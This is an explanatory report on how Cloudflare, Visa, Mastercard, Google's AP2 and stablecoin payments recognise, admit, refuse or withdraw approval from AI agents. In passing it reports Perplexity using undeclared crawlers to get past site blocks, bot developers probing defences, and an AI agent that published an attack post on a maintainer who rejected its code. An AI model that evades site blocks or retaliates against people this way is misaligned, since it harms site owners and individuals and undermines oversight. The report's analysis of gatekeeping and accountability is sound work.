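# Web platforms and payment networks as gatekeepers able to block AI agents

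## How websites and Cloudflare recognise and admit AI agents

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks for a person, such as comparing flights, filling in a form or buying groceries. It has to pass through websites, networks such as Cloudflare that sit between many websites and their visitors, and often card networks. Since 2025, the companies that run these have built ways to recognise, approve and refuse agents. The question is whether those systems let third parties cut off a misbehaving agent in practice.

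Gatekeepers are third-party companies whose consent an agent needs to reach a site or complete a payment, but which neither run the agent nor give it tasks. The company or person that runs the agent is its operator, and the person who gives it a task is its user. Recognising an agent only means knowing whose it is. Refusal means that one site, merchant or bank turns away a request. Withdrawal of approval means that whoever granted the agent a recognised status or credential removes it, and everyone who relied on it stops honouring it. The agent keeps running in all these cases. Only the operator, the company whose computers host the agent, or sometimes the user can shut it down.

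The simplest AI agents fetch a single page so that a chatbot can answer from it, as OpenAI's ChatGPT-User does. Others operate a whole browser: they load and read pages, click, and type into forms. That browser may run in a data centre, on machines belonging to the agent's operator or to a company that rents out remote browsers. It may also be the user's own, as when Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude controls Chrome. In every case, the website receives ordinary HTTP requests, the same kind a person's browser sends.

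On a large part of the web, those requests reach Cloudflare before they reach the site. A site owner who signs up directs the domain's traffic to Cloudflare's servers, which either answer with a stored copy of the page or pass the request to the owner's server. Cloudflare can therefore examine a request, test the visitor or drop the connection before the site's server receives anything. More than 20% of web domains are behind Cloudflare, according to Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules*, the company's announcement of its July 2026 rules. This figure gives only a rough idea of how often an agent carrying out a task will encounter Cloudflare, because it counts domains rather than visits or sales. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half the traffic reaching sites behind Cloudflare is now automated, and that AI agents are the fastest-growing part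 of it.

### Why older signals cannot identify an agent

A website has to identify automated visitors before it can treat one differently from another. For most of the web's history, site owners have relied on robots.txt files, user-agent strings and IP addresses, but an operator acting in bad faith can get round all three.

A robots.txt file is a plain text file in which a site owner tells particular automated visitors which pages to avoid. Compliance is voluntary, and in 2025 Cloudflare found such a file on only 37% of the 10,000 most popular domains. The file also doesn't help a site identify its visitors, because it only carries instructions from the site to them. The user-agent string, a line in each request, names the software sending the request, but the sender writes that line, so anyone can claim to be Google's crawler.

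IP addresses are harder to fake, because the site's reply has to reach the address that the request came from. They work well for recognising a search company's crawler if the company owns the addresses it uses. They work poorly for agents, because many customers of one cloud host share the same addresses, operators can move to new ones, and an agent working in the user's own browser has the user's IP address. Cloudflare complained, among other things, that the AI search company Perplexity kept changing both its user agent and the networks it sent requests from.

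### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare announced in May 2025, replaces these signals with a cryptographic signature. The operator signs the agent's requests with a secret key, and the receiver checks the signature with the matching public key. The signature format comes from RFC 9421, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard for signing HTTP messages.

Cloudflare's developer documentation page *Web Bot Auth* describes how an agent's operator registers with Cloudflare. The operator first generates a key pair for Ed25519, a common signature scheme in which the private key makes signatures and the public key can only check them. The operator then publishes the public key in a directory at a fixed path on its own domain. The response that serves the directory must carry a signature for every key listed, so that nobody can copy another operator's directory and register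 it as their own. Finally, the operator submits the directory's address to Cloudflare and waits for approval.

Suppose that an operator with a directory at agent.example sends its agent to shop.example at noon, universal time, on 1 December 2026. Besides its usual contents the request carries three extra headers, with these values in them:

| Item | Value in this example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
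| Signature-Agent header | the HTTPS address of agent.example, in double quotes | shows where the public key is |
| Signed components | the site's domain and the Signature-Agent header | tie the signature to shop.example and to this operator |
| Created | 1796126400 | noon, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| Expires | 1796126460 | one minute later |
| Key identifier | a short hash of the public key | picks one key out of the directory |
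| Tag | web-bot-auth | marks what the signature is for |
| Signature header | 64 bytes of encoded data | the signature itself |

The operator's software writes the signed components and the other values as a few lines of text, in the layout specified by RFC 9421, and signs that text with the private key. The receiver fetches the directory, or uses a saved copy, and finds the key that matches the identifier. It then rebuilds the lines of text from the request it received and checks the signature against them. If someone has redirected the request to a different shop, the domain in the rebuilt text won't match the signed one and the check will fail. After 12:01 Cloudflare will not try to verify the request. Its documentation recommends short lifetimes and suggests that a minute is often enough, though the sample request on the same page allows an hour.

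The expiry time matters because the signature in this example covers the domain but not the page or anything the agent typed into a form. Someone who obtained the headers could attach them to another request to the same shop until they expired. Operators can reduce this risk by signing more of the request, or by adding a random value that a careful receiver will accept only once.

RFC 9421 is a finished standard, but the rules for using it to identify bots are still being drafted. Cloudflare's documentation relies on two IETF drafts, one for the key directory (version 03) and one for the protocol (version 02). Later drafts changed the layout of the Signature-Agent header, and Cloudflare rejects the newer layout. An operator who followed the latest draft would fail the check on a fifth of the web's domains. Such mismatches are common while a standard is unfinished, and this one is easy to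 fix, but for now operators need to follow the version Cloudflare has implemented to pass its check.

Adoption of signing is harder to measure. In *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, Rijo (2026) put machines at 57.4% of requests, but that figure counts all automated traffic, signed or not. OpenAI signs its ChatGPT agent's requests, several companies that rent out remote browsers also sign theirs, and card networks have built their own agent schemes on the method. Signing is only one way for a bot to prove its identity to Cloudflare. Operators of conventional crawlers can rely on older checks, such as looking up which domain an IP address belongs to.

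### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that someone holding the operator's private key signed those parts of the request, for that site, within the stated time. If someone steals the key, their requests will also pass until the operator removes it from its directory. They may pass for some time afterwards, because the sample directory in Cloudflare's documentation lets receivers keep their copy for a day. Cloudflare can stop accepting the key but cannot cancel it, because the operator controls it.

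The signature lets a site know which operator to complain to or block. It doesn't ensure good behaviour, because an agent can sign every request correctly while it overloads a server or fills a shop's baskets with goods it will never buy.

The signature also doesn't identify the user, which is the more awkward gap for agents. With a remote browser, the signer is usually the company that supplies the browser, but the instructions come from one of its many customers. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) notes that agents act for millions of people, but servers can identify only an intermediary, not the user. A shop that traces bad behaviour to a browser company can either block the company and all its well-behaved customers, or put up with the behaviour while it asks the company to find the culprit.

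To show who controls a bot, Cloudflare's public directory marks each entry as "direct", where the operator controls the activity, or "intermediary", where end users can. Lee and Becker also proposed using an existing HTTP header, Forwarded, to name the operator behind an intermediary. They gave the example of a site that trusts the payments company Stripe but not everyone who has used Stripe's tools in a weekend project. The header in their illustration names OpenAI, so it would still identify a company rather than the person who set the task. They conceded that such a system may only work for users who can accept being identifiable, and that small sources of traffic need privacy. Sites could refuse agents more selectively only if agents disclosed more about the people they work for.

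### From blocking crawlers to admitting agents

Cloudflare's first default for AI bots applied to crawlers, which copy pages in bulk. In July 2025 Cloudflare announced that it would block crawlers that collect material for training models on sites newly joining its network, unless the owner allowed them. Owners could also choose to block AI bots only on pages with advertisements, an approach Cloudflare later extended to agents.

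The following month, Cloudflare created a separate class for agents, called "signed agents". Lee set out three conditions for it in *The age of agents*. End users generally direct the agent, whereas a single company directs a crawler. The platform the agent runs on signs its requests with Web Bot Auth, and Cloudflare validates the signatures. The agent also complies with Cloudflare's policy for signed agents. The first four admitted were OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, the open-source agent Goose from the payments company Block, and two suppliers of remote browsers, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Cloudflare also included its own remote browser, Browser Rendering.

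The signed agent label did not guarantee that sites would admit an agent. Cloudflare kept giving Browser Rendering's traffic a bot score of 1, the rating for visitors that are certainly automated, so a site that blocked everything with that score would have blocked Browser Rendering too. The label was meant to let sites make an exception, and Lee promised large customers a rule that would allow or block signed agents as a group.

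Signed agents were also distinct from "Verified" bots, Cloudflare's older category for automated visitors whose operators are open about what they are and what they do. Browser Rendering could not qualify as Verified because its customers decide which sites it visits. Cloudflare's URL Scanner runs on Browser Rendering but did qualify, because a single team directs and can answer for all its traffic, which it signs with a separate key.

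In October 2025 Cloudflare proposed a common format for agent registries, which are lists of approved agents and the public keys that sites or networks use to check their signatures. A registry in this format is a list of addresses, each leading to one agent's keys and a short description of the agent. Anyone can publish such a list, and a site can choose which lists to trust. If the format spread, a site could check signatures without accepting Cloudflare's judgement about which agents to approve, and an agent removed from one list might remain on others.

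### The rules of July 2026

On 1 July 2026 Cloudflare replaced its single switch for AI bots with separate controls for three categories, available to all customers, including those on free plans. Search covers bots that index a site to answer questions about it later. Training covers bots that gather material to train or fine-tune a model. Agent covers automation that acts for a person, usually in real time, including both simple page-fetchers and agents that drive a browser. For each category, site owners could allow the traffic, block it everywhere, or block it only on pages with advertisements. A block applies to Verified bots in the category and, according to Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots*, to unverified ones too.

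The three settings rely on BotBase, Cloudflare's database of known bots and agents. It sorts them into eleven behaviours, including "Transact", which covers checkout actions on a user's behalf. The settings available to every customer do not make this distinction, so a small shop that blocks the Agent category blocks shopping agents as well as those that only read. Customers of Cloudflare's enterprise bot service can look up a single bot in BotBase, copy its identifier and write a rule for that bot alone. Since August 2026, bot operators have been able to use Cloudflare's *BotBase for Operators* (2026) to submit their bots, declare how they behave and track their applications.

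The July announcement also set new defaults that would take effect on 15 September. For domains joining after that date, Cloudflare would block Training and Agent traffic on pages with advertisements and allow Search. Lee and Becker reasoned that an advertisement is a sign that the owner meant a person to see the page. Cloudflare would apply the strictest of the owner's rules to crawlers that combine search with training, including Google's.

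The block on agents seems never to have taken effect. On 21 August, Lee announced in *Say it once* that new customers would start with no blocks. Owners who state that they earn money from advertisements on the domain get one default, a "Disallow" setting for Training, and none for agents. The changes that took effect on 15 September also concerned training, according to Rijo's *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (2026). Owners can now refuse training and still appear in the search results of Google, Apple and Microsoft, whose crawlers Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) designates as "Accountable". The stricter "Block" setting shuts those three crawlers out completely. Some of the confusion comes from Cloudflare's documentation, which Rijo found still described the July version. The later announcements suggest that agents are blocked on pages with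 advertisements only where the owner has chosen to block them.

Lee explained the change by saying that site owners want different things. A publisher may want to keep its articles out of AI models, while a furniture shop may want everything crawled so that its sofas come up when someone asks a chatbot for one. Rijo's report that 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training and under 1% block search supports this. Shops may well come to treat buying agents more like search than like training, since agents and search both bring in customers. If so, Cloudflare could not refuse agents generally without working against many of the businesses that pay it.

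### Verified status and how an operator loses it

Until July 2026, Cloudflare's basic bot-blocking product and the rule templates it gave to large customers let all Verified bots through by default. Lee and Becker ended that default. The product and templates still block unverified bots by default, but a Verified bot is now only "allowable", and the site owner's setting for its category decides whether it gets in. An agent that has never misbehaved can therefore be blocked on any site whose owner does not want agents.

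To gain Verified status, an operator must show that it represents its bot honestly and does not abuse the access it receives. The second requirement is broad, and Cloudflare has defined it in stages. In July it began recording how each bot uses the content it collects, on a scale from storing nothing, through indexing and linking back, to reproducing pages in full. Bots that reproduce pages in full cannot be Verified. Website owners can publish the level they accept in robots.txt, and a bot that Cloudflare catches abusing these signals loses its status. In August Lee added conditions for bots that do both search and training. Their operators must, among other things, honour a no-training request and show owners which pages they made available for training.

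In October, Cloudflare made its checks on Verified bots continuous. According to its *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026), the company keeps evaluating whether these bots honour robots.txt and respect HTTP 429, the reply a server gives to a visitor that is sending too many requests. Without continuous checks, a bot could behave well until it was approved and badly afterwards. But the criteria Cloudflare has described cover only how a bot crawls websites. An agent could meet all of them and still order the wrong goods, leak its user's address or take part in a fraud. Cloudflare's test of whether a bot abuses its access may be broad enough to cover such cases, but the company would struggle to detect them by monitoring requests on its network.

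Lee and Becker called the loss of trusted status across a fifth of the web's domains "a deterrent with teeth". Cloudflare has used this sanction, most prominently against Perplexity in 2025, and critics, including in Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare's troubling shift from guardian to gatekeeper*, object to one company having that power. The effect on an agent depends on each site owner's choices. The agent loses nothing on sites that block the Agent category, because it was already shut out, and it may still get into sites that have added no blocks. The loss matters on sites that admit only the agents Cloudflare has approved. Since the August revision, new customers have to opt in to that arrangement.

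## How payment networks approve agents and their purchases

An agent that has gained access to a shop's website still has to pay. In an ordinary card payment, the merchant sends the card details to its payment processor, which passes them over a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the bank that issued the card. That bank approves or declines the payment. The network writes the rules that banks and processors follow, so it can set conditions for agents at millions of merchants at once, even though it doesn't hold the cardholder's money.

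Visa and Mastercard approve agents and keep registries of them. Google's Agent Payments Protocol instead focuses on whether the user authorised a particular purchase, and it can work with unregistered agents.

The card schemes rely on tokens, which are stand-ins for card numbers. Mastercard's *Level 1 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for merchants, describes how an agent uses one. The user logs in to the agent's platform and authorises purchases, and the platform requests a token from the network. The agent types the token into the shop's normal card fields, and the shop's processor exchanges it with the network for the real card details. A token may be limited to one use, one merchant or a set period. The issuing bank or the network can cancel a token without cancelling the card behind it.

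### Visa Intelligent Commerce and the Trusted Agent Protocol

Visa approves agents through its Visa Intelligent Commerce programme. The Trusted Agent Protocol, which Visa announced in October 2025, lets an agent prove to a shop that it has been approved. Visa vets the agent, ties a signing key to it and lists the public key in a registry. The shop, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, checks the agent's signature against that registry.

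Visa listed three kinds of information that an agent can send:

- **Agent intent:** the agent is a trusted one, and it wants to see details of a specific product or buy it.
- **Consumer recognition:** whether the user has an account with the shop or has dealt with it before.
- **Payment information:** optional data to suit the shop's preferred checkout or payment method.

With the user's consent, the second and third can include an email address, a loyalty number or a reference to a card the shop already has on file, according to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025). The shop can therefore learn which customer the agent is working for, which a plain Web Bot Auth signature doesn't reveal.

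The protocol builds on Web Bot Auth. Lohe and Allen explain in *Securing agentic commerce* that it makes the single-use random value compulsory and adds a tag showing whether the agent is browsing or paying. The signature also covers the page address. But the signature is the agent's, not the user's, so a shop that wants to know whether the user agreed to a purchase has to trust Visa's vetting of the operator.

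Visa has disclosed little about how it vets agents. Its head of growth, Rubail Birwadker, did not give the criteria or say whether Visa charges for approval, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. Visa also declined to say how many agents it had approved. Eco's *Visa Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) Explained*, a vendor's guide, describes plans for a federated directory that would make Visa's role less permanent. But Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* tells merchants how to recognise "Visa-approved" agents and does not mention the directory.

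Visa's programme has moved beyond a specification, but it is hard to tell how far. In April 2026 Visa began piloting a related service, Intelligent Commerce Connect, with partners including Amazon's cloud business, and planned a general release for June. It also announced a partnership with OpenAI in 2026. Mastercard's guide cites a Visa forecast that agents will make millions of purchases by the 2026 holiday season.

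### Mastercard Agent Pay

Mastercard launched Agent Pay in April 2025 and added a framework for merchants that October. Fourez (2025) explained in *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* that Mastercard registers and verifies each agent before letting it pay with "agentic tokens". According to Eco's *What Is Mastercard Agent Pay?*, each token ties a card to a specific agent, a range of merchants and the terms of the user's consent. Mastercard could therefore cancel a token, which would end one agent's access to one user's card, or remove the agent's registration, which would affect everyone who uses that agent.

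According to Mastercard, an agent must meet four standards to be certified by a card network. It must confirm the user's identity and get explicit authorisation, avoid handling raw card numbers, record accurately what the user asked for, and follow privacy rules. It also may not pay with a card that a shop has on file, even when logged in to the user's account there, because the issuing bank would not see that an agent was involved. Mastercard leaves agents to follow this rule and doesn't require merchants to enforce it. The bank could mistake a registered agent that broke the rule for an ordinary customer.

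PPC Land's *Mastercard bets future payments run through AI agents instead of people* quotes Mastercard's product documentation as saying that "only registered agents can transact". This is true only of agentic tokens. Registration makes an agent easier to trust, but an unregistered agent can still try to pay with the customer's ordinary card details. Some people run open-source agents such as OpenClaw themselves, without registering them with any network. Mastercard tells merchants to apply their usual card security checks to these agents and not to block them solely because they are unregistered.

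Agent Pay has processed real purchases. Mastercard offered it first to Citi and U.S. Bank cardholders and planned to reach all its US cardholders by the 2025 holidays, according to PaymentsJournal's *Mastercard upgrades agentic commerce platform ahead of the holidays*. By spring 2026 it had also completed live purchases in Thailand and Latin America. According to the technical guide for merchants, shops should reject signatures that are valid for more than eight minutes, but the guide's own sample request is valid for an hour. Its sample checking code also rejects the tag that Mastercard's agents use, so a shop that copied the code unchanged would turn away agents that Mastercard had approved.

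### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. In April 2026 it released version 0.2, which added purchases made while the user is away, and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. FIDO's working groups now develop the specification. In July 2026, Lumar, which assesses how ready websites are for agents, described AP2 as still in early pilots, with no verified production use by a third party.

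AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that the protocol cannot prevent prompt injection, in which text on a web page or elsewhere tricks a model into following an attacker's instructions. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker. The other parties check the agent's purchases against mandates, which are signed records of what the user has authorised. Ordinary software, not a language model, has to make these checks.

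A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the merchant's processor and to the credential provider, typically a digital wallet, which supplies the means of payment. Either mandate can be open, setting limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find, or closed, approving a specific basket or payment.

| Document | What it contains | Who signs it | Who checks it |
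|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | the finished basket and its price | merchant | agent's platform |
| Open mandates | the user's limits and the agent's public key | user, or operator on the user's behalf | whoever checks the matching closed mandate |
| Closed checkout mandate | approval of one basket | user (or operator) if the user is present, otherwise the agent | merchant |
| Closed payment mandate | approval of one amount, payee and means of payment | user (or operator) if the user is present, otherwise the agent | credential provider, card network where involved, merchant's processor |

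The user approves a mandate on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, such as a screen in a wallet app. The surface must run on ordinary software, so that a language model can't sign on its own or alter what the user sees. Each closed mandate contains a hash, a short code computed from the merchant's signed checkout. If anyone changes the basket afterwards, the hash no longer matches the checkout and the merchant has to reject the mandate.

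There are two ways to establish that the user agreed, and the choice between them affects who can later cut an agent off. In the first, a bank or other issuer gives the user a digital credential, and the user signs mandates with it. In the second, the agent's operator runs the approval screen and signs with its own key, so merchants and wallets have to decide which operators to trust.

### Buying running shoes for at most $120

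Suppose a user tells an agent to buy running shoes for at most $120 and not to ask again before paying. The agent uses AP2 mandates, and the user pays with a card whose network keeps a registry of agents. AP2's *Flow Examples* allow this combination because the wallet may share the payment mandate with the network and receive a token in return.

The agent first turns the request into limits that software can check. It finds two suitable models in the user's size and drafts open mandates for one pair of either model, from any of three shops, at no more than 12,000 cents ($120), by midnight on Sunday. The user reads the draft on the trusted surface and approves it with a fingerprint. Careful reading matters because the agent wrote the draft and AP2 doesn't require any particular limit. If the draft left out the two models, the agent could spend the $120 on something else at those shops.

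The agent then visits the shops, signing its requests as a registered agent. On Saturday one shop cuts its price from $135 to $112. The shop sends a signed checkout, and the agent signs the closed mandates. The wallet confirms that the price and the shop are within the user's limits and gets a token from the network. The shop checks the basket and passes the token to its processor, which checks the payment mandate. The issuing bank then approves the payment, and the shop and its processor return signed receipts.

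Several parties could have stopped this purchase, with very different effects on the agent's other work:

| Stage | Who could stop it | What they would refuse or withdraw | What would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the limits | User | the mandates | this purchase |
| Any time | Operator | service to one user, or its own signing key | one user's agent, or the signed requests of every agent using that key |
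| Visiting the shop | Merchant | access to its site | this purchase, or every agent of the operator at that shop |
| Visiting the shop | Card network | the operator's place in the registry | recognition of every agent of that operator, wherever merchants rely on the registry |
| Getting the token | Wallet or card network | one token, or all tokens for the operator | this purchase, or all the operator's agents using that wallet or network's tokens |
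| Authorising the payment | Issuing bank | approval of the payment, or the user's token | this purchase, or this agent's use of the user's card |

The issuing bank could do more than its row shows. If the payment data identifies the agent, a bank could decline every purchase by one operator's agents, though only on its own customers' cards. A bank that is suspicious but not ready to decline a payment can ask the user to confirm it, through the same kind of check people see when they shop online themselves.

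The mandate is effective against overspending. If the shoes had cost $125, the wallet would have had to refuse the payment mandate, however trusted the agent was. The mandate is less effective against repeat purchases. AP2 forbids an agent to reuse an open mandate until it receives a receipt rejecting the previous attempt, but it relies on the agent's own software to follow that rule. Wallets, networks and processors may reject duplicates, but the protocol does not require them to. A faulty agent could therefore buy a pair from each of the three shops, for up to $360 in all, unless one of those parties noticed.

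### Who can withdraw an agent's approval

A central registry gives the power to withdraw an agent's approval mainly to the network. If Visa or Mastercard removes an agent's entry, every merchant that relies on the registry should stop recognising the agent once the merchant's records are up to date, without having to investigate the agent or agree with the decision. Cloudflare could extend the effect of removal. Lohe and Allen announced plans for a rule that would let registered agents past a site's other bot protections, and an agent removed from the registry would lose that exemption too.

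With signed mandates, how an operator can be blocked depends on who vouches for the user's consent. If the operator signs, each merchant or wallet can drop it from its own trusted list, but others may keep it. If the user signs with a credential from a bank, AP2 lets that credential authorise many agents, and merchants need not trust each operator. The bank could revoke the credential, but this would cut off all of that user's agents and would not stop the operator's agents from working for other people. No single company has an obvious way to remove a bad operator under this arrangement.

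BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol*, which promoted BIAN's own add-on, criticised the first version of AP2 because removing an agent meant updating the approved list at every processor by hand. Version 0.2 of AP2 addresses another of BIAN's complaints by letting users set detailed limits on a purchase, but it still has no procedure for withdrawing trust from an operator everywhere at once.

AP2 also has no procedure for revoking a signed mandate before it expires. It recommends short expiry times, and its sample mandates last an hour. It also recommends that agents let users manage active mandates. A user who wants to stop a misbehaving agent might therefore depend on that agent's own controls. If those fail, the user would have to ask the bank or wallet to block the payment.

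Little has been published about how an operator could lose its approval. Visa's developer introduction explains how merchants recognise approved agents, but does not set out grounds for removal, notice requirements or a right of appeal. Mastercard's four standards suggest some grounds, since an agent that started storing card numbers would no longer meet them. But the standards don't specify who decides, how much warning the operator gets or how it could contest the decision. Card networks usually put such terms in their rules and contracts, so operators may have more protection than the developer pages suggest.

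AP2's documentation covers none of the three points. The closest it comes to notice is the signed receipt that a merchant or processor must return when it rejects a mandate. The receipt includes an error code, so the operator can learn that a purchase failed and roughly why. But AP2 doesn't require anyone to tell an operator that they have stopped trusting it, and it doesn't designate anyone to hear complaints.

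The two approaches are starting to merge. In March 2026 Mastercard released Verifiable Intent, a standard it developed with Google for linking a user's identity and instructions to the resulting purchase. According to Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, the standard is compatible with AP2 and has also been given to FIDO. If Agent Pay adopts it fully, a purchase could need both a registered agent and proof of what the user wanted. The network could still remove the agent, and banks and merchants would have better evidence for refusing a particular purchase.

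### Paying without a card network

An agent can avoid card networks by paying in a stablecoin, a digital currency whose issuer aims to keep its value fixed, usually at one dollar per coin. x402, a protocol that Coinbase introduced in 2025, builds such payments into ordinary web requests. When an agent requests something that costs money, the site replies with HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required", and its terms. The agent resends the request with a signed payment from its digital wallet. The site checks the payment and has it recorded on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company runs.

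Cloudflare's toolkit for building agents supported x402 before it supported either card scheme, according to Lohe and Allen. Visa has worked with Coinbase to make its own protocol compatible with x402. AP2's developers provide a sample purchase that combines x402 with mandates, so the user could pay in stablecoins and keep the $120 limit. But the shoe shop would have to accept stablecoins, and the user would lose the card network's process for disputing a payment.

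No issuing bank or card network is involved in this kind of payment, but other companies can still stop it. The shop or Cloudflare can reject the agent's request. Many sites use a facilitator, a company that checks x402 payments and submits them to the blockchain. The facilitator can refuse a payment, though the site could then switch to another facilitator or process payments itself. A company that holds the wallet's keys can refuse to sign the payment, and an exchange can refuse to sell the user any coins.

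The issuer of the stablecoin may have the strongest power. Circle, which issues USDC, can freeze the coins at a particular blockchain address. This stops one user's agent from spending those coins if each user has a separate address, but it stops payments for all users if the operator keeps their money at one address. The operator can create a new address almost at once, but it can't move the frozen coins there.

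## Whether refusing an agent amounts to stopping it

An agent that a shop or bank has refused can try another shop, pay another way or move on to a different task. Withdrawing the agent's approval blocks it from more places at once, but the operator can still send it to anyone who never asked for approval.

Only shutting an agent down ends the program itself. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) mentions NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform as a tool for this. It confines each agent to an isolated environment and can quarantine it from separate hardware if it tries to leave. Some gatekeepers also host agents. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) includes sample code for an agent that reads a pizzeria's menu. The agent's code, model and browser all run on Cloudflare's machines, so Cloudflare could shut it down, whereas it can only refuse agents that run elsewhere.

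Refusal may still be enough in practice, since an agent that no shop will serve can't overspend. The "deterrent with teeth" that Lee and Becker described works on operators, who will control their agents if they fear losing trusted status. When an operator can't or won't control its agent, deterrence isn't enough. Cutting the agent off then works only if the agent needs the gatekeeper, and if the gatekeeper can recognise the agent, tell it apart from well-behaved ones, and learn of the harm early enough to prevent most of it.

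### Harm outside the gatekeeper's reach

Cloudflare handles only requests sent to sites and services behind it. An agent may send fraudulent emails through an email provider, or delete a company's files through a storage service's software interface with a key the company gave it. The email provider can close the account and the storage service can cancel the key, but neither would necessarily know that Cloudflare or Visa had stopped approving the agent. The same is true of sites outside Cloudflare's network, which make up most of the web's domains.

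Refusing an agent can also move the harm elsewhere. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the charting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from a GitHub account that appeared to belong to an AI agent. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written attacking him, as Willison recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). Shambaugh described the agent as "of unknown ownership" in a summary that Schneier reproduced in *Malicious AI* (2026). A commenter there objected that nobody can know whether the agent acted on its own unless they have seen its instructions. Either way, Shambaugh could keep the code out of matplotlib but could not control what the agent published.

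Agents depend most on a gatekeeper when they can't do the task anywhere else. An agent booking a seat on a particular flight has to go through the airline or a ticket seller, and if it pays by card, it also needs a card network and a bank. An agent gathering information can usually find another source, as Cloudflare saw when it tested Perplexity.

### Agents that do not declare themselves

Signatures identify only the agents whose operators choose to sign. An operator that loses its approval can stop signing, which helps if a site blocks disapproved agents but admits visitors it doesn't recognise. The site can't turn away all unsigned traffic, because people's ordinary browsers don't sign their requests either, so it has to work out which unsigned visitors are automated.

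A site can refuse an agent without stopping it, as Cloudflare's dispute with Perplexity in August 2025 suggests. Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity was still reaching their pages, although they had disallowed it in robots.txt and blocked both of its declared bots. Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe Cloudflare's test in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. Cloudflare bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and nobody had publicised, forbade all automated access in robots.txt, and blocked the declared bots. When Cloudflare asked Perplexity about the domains, it still gave detailed answers about their content.

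Cloudflare attributed 20 to 25 million requests a day to Perplexity's declared bot and another 3 to 6 million, across tens of thousands of domains, to undeclared traffic. Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT. OpenAI's bot read robots.txt and stopped. When Cloudflare removed the robots.txt restriction but served a block page, the bot stopped again, and no other visitor tried to fetch the pages.

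Perplexity rejected the accusation in a blog post, arguing that fetching a page because a user has asked about it is different from crawling. It also said that most of the traffic Cloudflare blamed on it from Browserbase, the remote-browser company, had nothing to do with Perplexity. The test domains are strong evidence that something was fetching blocked pages for Perplexity, since almost nobody else knew they existed. The daily totals are weaker evidence, because they depend on Cloudflare's method of attributing undeclared traffic.

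Cloudflare removed Perplexity's Verified status and added the undeclared traffic to a blocking rule that all its customers could use. The loss of status can't have made much difference to the customers who had complained, because they were already blocking both declared bots and needed a way to detect the undeclared traffic. Corral and colleagues reported that Cloudflare's systems had scored all the undeclared traffic they observed as automated, and that none of it could pass the tests given to suspected bots. But that result excludes any traffic they failed to link to Perplexity, and Cloudflare investigated only after customers complained. When the block worked, Perplexity answered in less detail from other sources, including other websites.

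In the summer of 2026, Cloudflare launched a more ambitious detection system, Precursor, which adds a script to a site's pages and tracks how a visitor behaves, including how the cursor moves, for the whole visit. In one 24-hour period it recorded 206 million evaluations across 73,438 zones (roughly, domains), or about 2,800 per zone, according to Lee and Elmore's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*. These figures show how widely sites use Precursor but not how accurate it is. Measuring its accuracy would require knowing how many agents it misses and how many people it mistakes for agents.

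Lee and Elmore also found that suspicious behaviour often starts partway through a visit, and that control of a session often passes from a person to an agent and back. A shopper might browse for shoes and leave the checkout to an agent. A site that blocks the session when the agent takes over loses a sale to a real customer.

Some undeclared agents get through, and refusing others can help their developers learn what gets an agent blocked. If a site always responds to a suspected bot in the same way, a malicious developer can probe its defences until something works, which Lee and Elmore call the "Bot Antibiotic Problem". Cloudflare therefore plans to let sites vary their responses at random or feed suspected bots false content, such as made-up prices. False prices could backfire on shops, because an honest shopping agent that Cloudflare had misjudged would report them to its user.

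### One signature, millions of users

Blocking a signed agent can mean blocking the whole platform that signs for it. Cloudflare acknowledged in 2025 that this could shut out every honest user of the platform, but blocking everything else from the same source is often its best response when it detects an attack. If ten of a platform's million users are fraudsters, a site that blocks the platform also turns away 999,990 honest users.

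Whether a site should block all of a platform's agents because of one depends on what went wrong. If a user told the agent to commit fraud, the other users have done nothing to deserve the block. But if the agent's software is faulty, every user's agent may have the same fault, and the site may be right to block them all. The threat of a block also gives the platform a reason to find the culprit. That threat is less credible against the largest platforms, because blocking them would lose the site so many customers.

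Lee and Becker proposed a Forwarded header in which an intermediary names the operator it is working for and could also state how that operator will use the site's content. This would let sites target their refusals somewhat more narrowly. A site could refuse one customer of a remote-browser company without refusing the rest, and its decision to allow an operator would hold even if the request came through three trusted intermediaries. But the site has to trust the intermediary to name the right operator, and the operator may itself have millions of users.

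Cloudflare addressed the problem of individual users on 5 November 2026 in "Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)", which Rijo (2026) describes in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*. Bryan Becker, who wrote it, argued that sites used to be able to block intermediaries and ask users to visit directly, but won't be able to once most traffic comes from agents. He proposed that a site should be able to recognise, serve and hold accountable users who come through agents, as it would users who visit directly. The agent and its operator would also be accountable, because an agent can do things no person could. Cloudflare announced a coalition to take this work to standards bodies but did not name its members.

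Sites can already act against an individual user who has an account. Cloudflare's *Follow the thread* (2026) introduced a dashboard for investigating abuse through "Hashed User IDs", codes that Cloudflare generates for individual accounts. In November Cloudflare connected these IDs to personal agents. A site can now see which agents have acted for an account and block that account without blocking the agent for everyone else, according to AiSeek's *Cloudflare adds personal-agent analytics across security and account-abuse tools* (2026). Site owners can also set a separate rule for each personal agent that Cloudflare supports. An account block doesn't affect visitors who haven't logged in, and users can get round it if they can easily open a second account.

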